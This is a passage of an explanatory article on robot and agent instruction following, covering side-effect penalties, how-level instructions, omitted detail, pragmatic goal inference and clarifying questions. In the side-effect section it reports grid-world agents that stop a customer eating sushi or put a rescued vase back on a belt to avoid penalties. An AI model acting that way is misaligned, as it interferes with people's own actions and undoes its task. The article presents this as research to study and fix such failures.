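An exact goal state rules out leaving the cup on the floor, because the photograph shows the cup on the table. This advantage covers only damage that remains at the end and that the state records. If the state lists only positions, a cracked cup in the right place passes, and so does an attempt in which the arm hit someone's hand on the way. The exact state also rules out harmless differences. If someone drinks the coffee and puts the cup down elsewhere, the robot has to put it back.

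Users can also state the limits themselves, in words or as a "never" formula in temporal logic, but they have to anticipate what could go wrong. In one task from *LEAF* (2026), lifting a ketchup bottle knocks a neighbouring box off a tray, and the instruction includes the sentence "Everything else must stay on the tray." Another instruction requires every other item on the table to keep its exact position and orientation, so everything except the ketchup has an exact target.

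### A penalty for side effects

Krakovna and colleagues wanted a penalty that works without a list of things to protect. At each step, the agent receives

r(s, a) − β · d(s′; b)

Here r is the ordinary reward, s′ is the state after the action, and b is a *baseline*, a state to compare it with. The function d measures how far the agent has departed from the baseline, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Their measure, *relative reachability*, is based on which states the agent can still get to:

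d(s′; b) = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(b; x) − R(s′; x), 0)

The sum covers every state x in S. In the simplest version, R(s′; x) is 1 if the agent can get from s′ to x and 0 if it can't.

Suppose a robot can stand in 10 places in a room with two vases, each intact or broken. That makes 40 states, and the robot can reach all of them while both vases are intact. After it breaks one vase, it can reach only 20, so d is 0.5. If it breaks both, it can reach only 10, and d is 0.75. An older measure checks only whether the robot can return to the baseline, so it gives the maximum penalty of 1 whether the robot breaks one vase or a hundred.

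With β = 1, a shortcut that gains 0.2 by taking fewer steps isn't worth a penalty of 0.5. A robot told to make an omelette has to break eggs, which is also irreversible, but the reward for the omelette can outweigh the penalty. A constraint that forbade all irreversible changes would make the omelette impossible.

The baseline is hard to choose. If it is the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent changes that people make. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' grid worlds, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, the starting state can no longer be reached, so the agent takes the sushi off the belt to prevent this. An exact goal state causes the same problem when someone moves the cup.

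The baseline can instead be the state that would exist if the agent had never acted. But suppose the agent's task is to take a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. In the baseline the vase is broken, so after collecting its reward the agent puts the vase back on the belt to avoid further penalties. Krakovna and colleagues solve both problems by comparing each state with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its last action, and by simulating what follows in both cases to catch delayed effects.

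This worked in their small grid worlds, where a program can work out which states are reachable. Doing so on a real table would be much harder. The measure also gives every state the same weight, so it penalizes breaking an heirloom no more than breaking a jam jar.

### Instructions about how to act

A user may care how a robot carries out a task, such as which end of a carrot it holds. In *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (October 2026), Park, Kim and colleagues call instructions about such details *how-level* and instructions that name the task *what-level*. They reported that five vision-language-action models followed how-level instructions poorly.

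They collected failed attempts at simulated pick-and-place tasks and had another model write a one- or two-sentence correction from each video. In a manual check, 44 of 50 corrections fitted the actual failure. The robot then started again from the same position, either with the correction, with a version that reversed its advice, or with no advice but a new random seed. The table shows the share of failures that became successes, first for the published models and then for versions that Park and colleagues trained further.

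| Policies | New seed, no advice | Correct advice | Reversed advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three general models | 28.2% | 12.8% | 11.8% |
| Two models designed to follow instructions | 11.2% | 6.8% | 3.4% |
| All five, trained further on task labels | 13.1% | 5.9% | 3.8% |
| All five, trained further on descriptions of each movement | 14.4% | 12.1% | 9.6% |

The attempts with advice reused the random seed that had already led to failure, which may partly explain why a new seed did better. The comparison between correct and reversed advice doesn't have this problem. It showed no statistically significant difference for any of the published models, including LangForce, whose training was meant to strengthen the link between words and actions.

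Park and colleagues suspected that the training data was the cause, because one instruction typically covers a whole demonstration, in which the robot approaches, grasps and carries the object. They added 272,662 descriptions of individual movements to about 44,000 demonstrations. After this training, the gripper moved further in the advised direction with correct advice than with reversed advice in about 84 per cent of cases, compared with 53 per cent for the models trained further on task labels and 50 per cent for guessing. The words now affected the movement, but correct advice still rescued fewer failed attempts than a new random seed did.

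In a further test, one condition for success appeared only in the instruction. When the retrained policies lifted a carrot, they held it by the requested end 35 per cent of the time. When they placed a spoon on a towel, it was on the requested half 44 per cent of the time. A policy that ignored the instruction would average 50 per cent in both cases. The added descriptions mostly covered directions of movement and rarely mentioned parts of objects, so the policies had little chance to learn to follow these instructions.

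Guru, Argus and colleagues (2026), in *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense*, tested whether robots work out the right grip from the purpose of a task. Their instructions included "pick up the hot pan" and "pick up the mug to give to someone". In 500 simulated scenes, the robot had to lift the object and hold it by a suitable part, such as the pan's handle. To check the grip, a program found the five nearest grips in a labelled collection and accepted the robot's grip if at least three of them were labelled suitable.

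The five policies succeeded in 9.4 to 26.6 per cent of attempts. When Guru and colleagues dropped the grip requirement, the rates roughly doubled, so about half the successful lifts used the wrong part. Changing the wording to "pick up the pan by the handle", or just "pick up the pan", had little effect. Since stating the requirement didn't help, the robots' difficulty goes beyond inferring it. Guru and colleagues note that the robot data used to train all five policies contain almost no mention of where to grip.

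### What people leave out

Xu and Wu (2026), in *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, showed 50 people videos of 15 tasks and asked them to write the instruction they would give another person. They broke each task into events, each with an action, an object and a destination, and scored the 750 instructions on three measures. *Coverage* is the share of these items that the instruction expresses at all. *Groundedness* is the share it names directly, so that the listener needn't consult the scene. *Decomposition* is the number of separate steps in the instruction divided by the number of events.

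If the task is to move a banana to a bowl, the instruction "put the yellow fruit in the container" has a coverage of 1 but a groundedness of 1/3, because the listener has to look for the fruit and the container. "The banana should be in the bowl" scores 2/3 on both measures because it leaves out the action.

| Measure | Tasks with one event | Tasks with three or more |
|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 9.1 | 15.8 |
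| Coverage | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| Groundedness | 0.89 | 0.27 |
| Decomposition | 1.00 | 0.21 |

People wrote somewhat longer instructions for longer tasks but left out far more of the detail. Xu and Wu then generated instructions that left out the same kinds of detail for 120 simulated tasks and gave them to three policies. The policy π0.5 succeeded 38.0 per cent of the time when the instruction spelled out every action, object and destination. The next table shows how much its success rate fell when one feature of that full instruction changed.

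| Change | Example | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| References that depend on the scene | "the bin on the left" | 2.8 |
| Outcome instead of action | "The banana should be in the bowl" | 4.5 |
| Several events grouped | "Put the yellow mug and bowl in the left bin" | 7.6 |
| One description for a whole set | "Put all the yellow objects in the left bin" | 10.4 |
| References missing | "Put the yellow mug and the blue cup away" | 11.1 |
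| Only the purpose | "I want the objects sorted by color" | 15.2 |

An instruction that gives only the outcome is the simplest kind of goal region, and using one reduced success only slightly. The rows on grouped events and whole sets cover only tasks with several events, where even the full instruction succeeded only about 23.5 per cent of the time. Relative to that rate, describing a whole set at once lost 44 per cent of the successes, slightly more than the 40 per cent lost by stating only the purpose. People use such compressed descriptions most for long tasks, where the policies perform worst with them.

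Full instructions worked better when they were given one event at a time. This raised the success rate of the policy π0-FAST from 8.2 to 19.5 per cent, so part of the problem is carrying out several steps from one prompt. Missing references are a separate problem, because if the user doesn't say where "away" is, the robot has to infer it or ask.

### An instruction as evidence of what the speaker wants

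So far, an instruction has defined a goal region, and everything in the region has been equally acceptable. The alternative is to treat the sentence as something the speaker did, and to work out which goal would best explain it. This is called *pragmatic* inference. The listener uses Bayes' rule:

P(g | u) = P(u | g) · P(g) / Σ P(u | g′) · P(g′)

P(g) is how likely goal g is before anyone speaks, and P(u | g) is how likely a speaker with that goal is to use the sentence u. The sum covers all possible goals g′.

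A speaker who says "put the ball left of the block" on the 5-by-5 grid may accept any column to the left, or may also want the two objects in the same row. Suppose both goals are equally likely at first. A speaker who doesn't care about the row uses this sentence 30 per cent of the time and otherwise says something like "somewhere to the left". A speaker who wants the same row uses it 60 per cent of the time and otherwise says "directly left".

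| Goal | Before the sentence | Chance of the sentence | Product | After the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any column to the left | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 33% |
| The same, in the same row | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 67% |

In the earlier example, with the ball in row 1, column 4 and the block in row 3, column 3, the shortest solution took two moves and left the objects in different rows. This listener has a reason to make four moves instead, because putting the objects in the same row satisfies both goals.

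The same reasoning applies to the coffee cup. People who care about the cup rarely mention it, so they are about as likely to use the sentence as people who don't care. The sentence is therefore no evidence either way, and the listener should keep its prior belief. If 99 in 100 people want their cups left intact, this speaker probably does too. A success check based only on the sentence would pass the agent even if it broke the cup.

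*Unified Pragmatic Models for Generating and Following Instructions* (2017) tested this idea and found that adding pragmatic inference to learned models helped them follow and write multi-step instructions. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, built an assistant called CLIPS that also learns from what the speaker does. Each possible goal is a set of states. For each goal, CLIPS plans how the person and the assistant could reach it together, then estimates how likely the person would be to act and speak as they did, using a language model to score the sentence. CLIPS then takes the action with the lowest expected cost across the goals that remain possible.

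In one puzzle, a player who wants one of four gems asks for a red key when there are three red keys. CLIPS picks the one that fits the route the player seems to be taking. In another, the player asks for one red key but needs two, and CLIPS fetches both.

Across 30 such puzzles, CLIPS gave the true goal an average probability of 0.74, compared with 0.67 for human participants, 0.55 for a version that used only the sentence and 0.31 for one that used only the actions. An assistant that satisfied the literal words as efficiently as possible needed plans 1.55 times as long. But CLIPS started with a short list of equally likely goals, so the task didn't require background knowledge of what people care about, such as cups.

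Pragmatic inference can also go wrong. In *How to talk so AI will learn* (2022), it raised average reward by 0.42 for 1,203 instructions but lowered average reward by 0.067 for 1,569 descriptions. When a description stated a value, the pragmatic listener sometimes inferred a different one.

### When it pays to ask

A listener who is unsure what an instruction means can ask for the missing detail. In *When Contextual Inference Fails*, Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) set up a game in which a language model builds structures from instructions that sometimes omit a colour or a number. A correct structure earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 10, and asking a question loses 5. The answer is always correct, so asking leads to a net score of 5. A guess that is right with probability p scores 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10 on average, so asking gives the higher expected score when p is below 0.75.

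The models dealt with two speakers. The first left out a detail only when it matched the previous structure, so guessing that it matched was worth 10 points and asking wasted 5. For the second speaker, the same guess was right in only 4 of 12 cases and was worth −3.3 points on average. A good player would learn to question only the second speaker. The table shows the average number of questions per 20 instructions, 12 of which were incomplete.

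| Model | Reliable speaker | Unreliable speaker | Correct structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12.00 | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.50 | 9.50 | 89.4% |

None of the models adjusted its questions much to the speaker, although GPT-5.1 and Gemini had reported lower confidence with the unreliable speaker in a separate test. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

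Outside a game, some mistakes matter more than others. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026), a language model lists what the user might mean, simulates the answer to a possible question and estimates how much that answer would improve the next action. The assistant asks only if this gain outweighs the burden of asking. In the grid example, the four-move solution satisfies both goals, so a question could save at most two moves.

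On household tasks with simulated users, the method satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of preferences, compared with 44 per cent for a model trained to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. It also beat an assistant that always asked, by around 6 percentage points. When users could easily correct a mistake afterwards, the method often found no benefit in asking first. This suggests that a robot should act at once if it only has to push a ball, but ask first if it might break something.

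Questions also take effort to answer. Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026), in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain*, point out that a question can be efficient in theory but hard for the user, and that a wrong or uncertain answer may lead to more questions. Their robot therefore favours questions about features that people find easy to identify. Another robot system, *Ask-to-Clarify* (2025), resolves ambiguous instructions through dialogue before it moves. Röder (2026), in *Language Grounding in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Goal-Oriented Robotics*, instead lets the operator correct the robot in words after it has misunderstood.

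Research on software agents has more data on how often agents ask clarifying questions and how much asking helps. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) found that when descriptions of software faults were incomplete, asking a simulated user improved performance by up to 74 per cent, but most models didn't ask unless prompted. *Asking What Matters* (2026) reports that performance often levelled off or fell as agents asked more questions, and that a model trained to choose useful, answerable questions matched GPT-5 with an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. The agent in *CLEAT* (2026) learned to ask for clarification on 85.6 per cent of vague instructions, and correctly judged whether a question was needed in 84 per cent of all cases, vague or clear.

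*AM-Bench* (2026) compared software frameworks for running agents on tasks with incomplete instructions. Agents asked for clarification 8.5 to 10.7 per cent of the time in most frameworks and 26.6 per cent of the time in one. The study estimates that answers would mainly help agents complete the task and would do little to stop them from breaking constraints. Perhaps agents notice missing information when they need it to finish, but overlook a missing restriction because they can finish without it.
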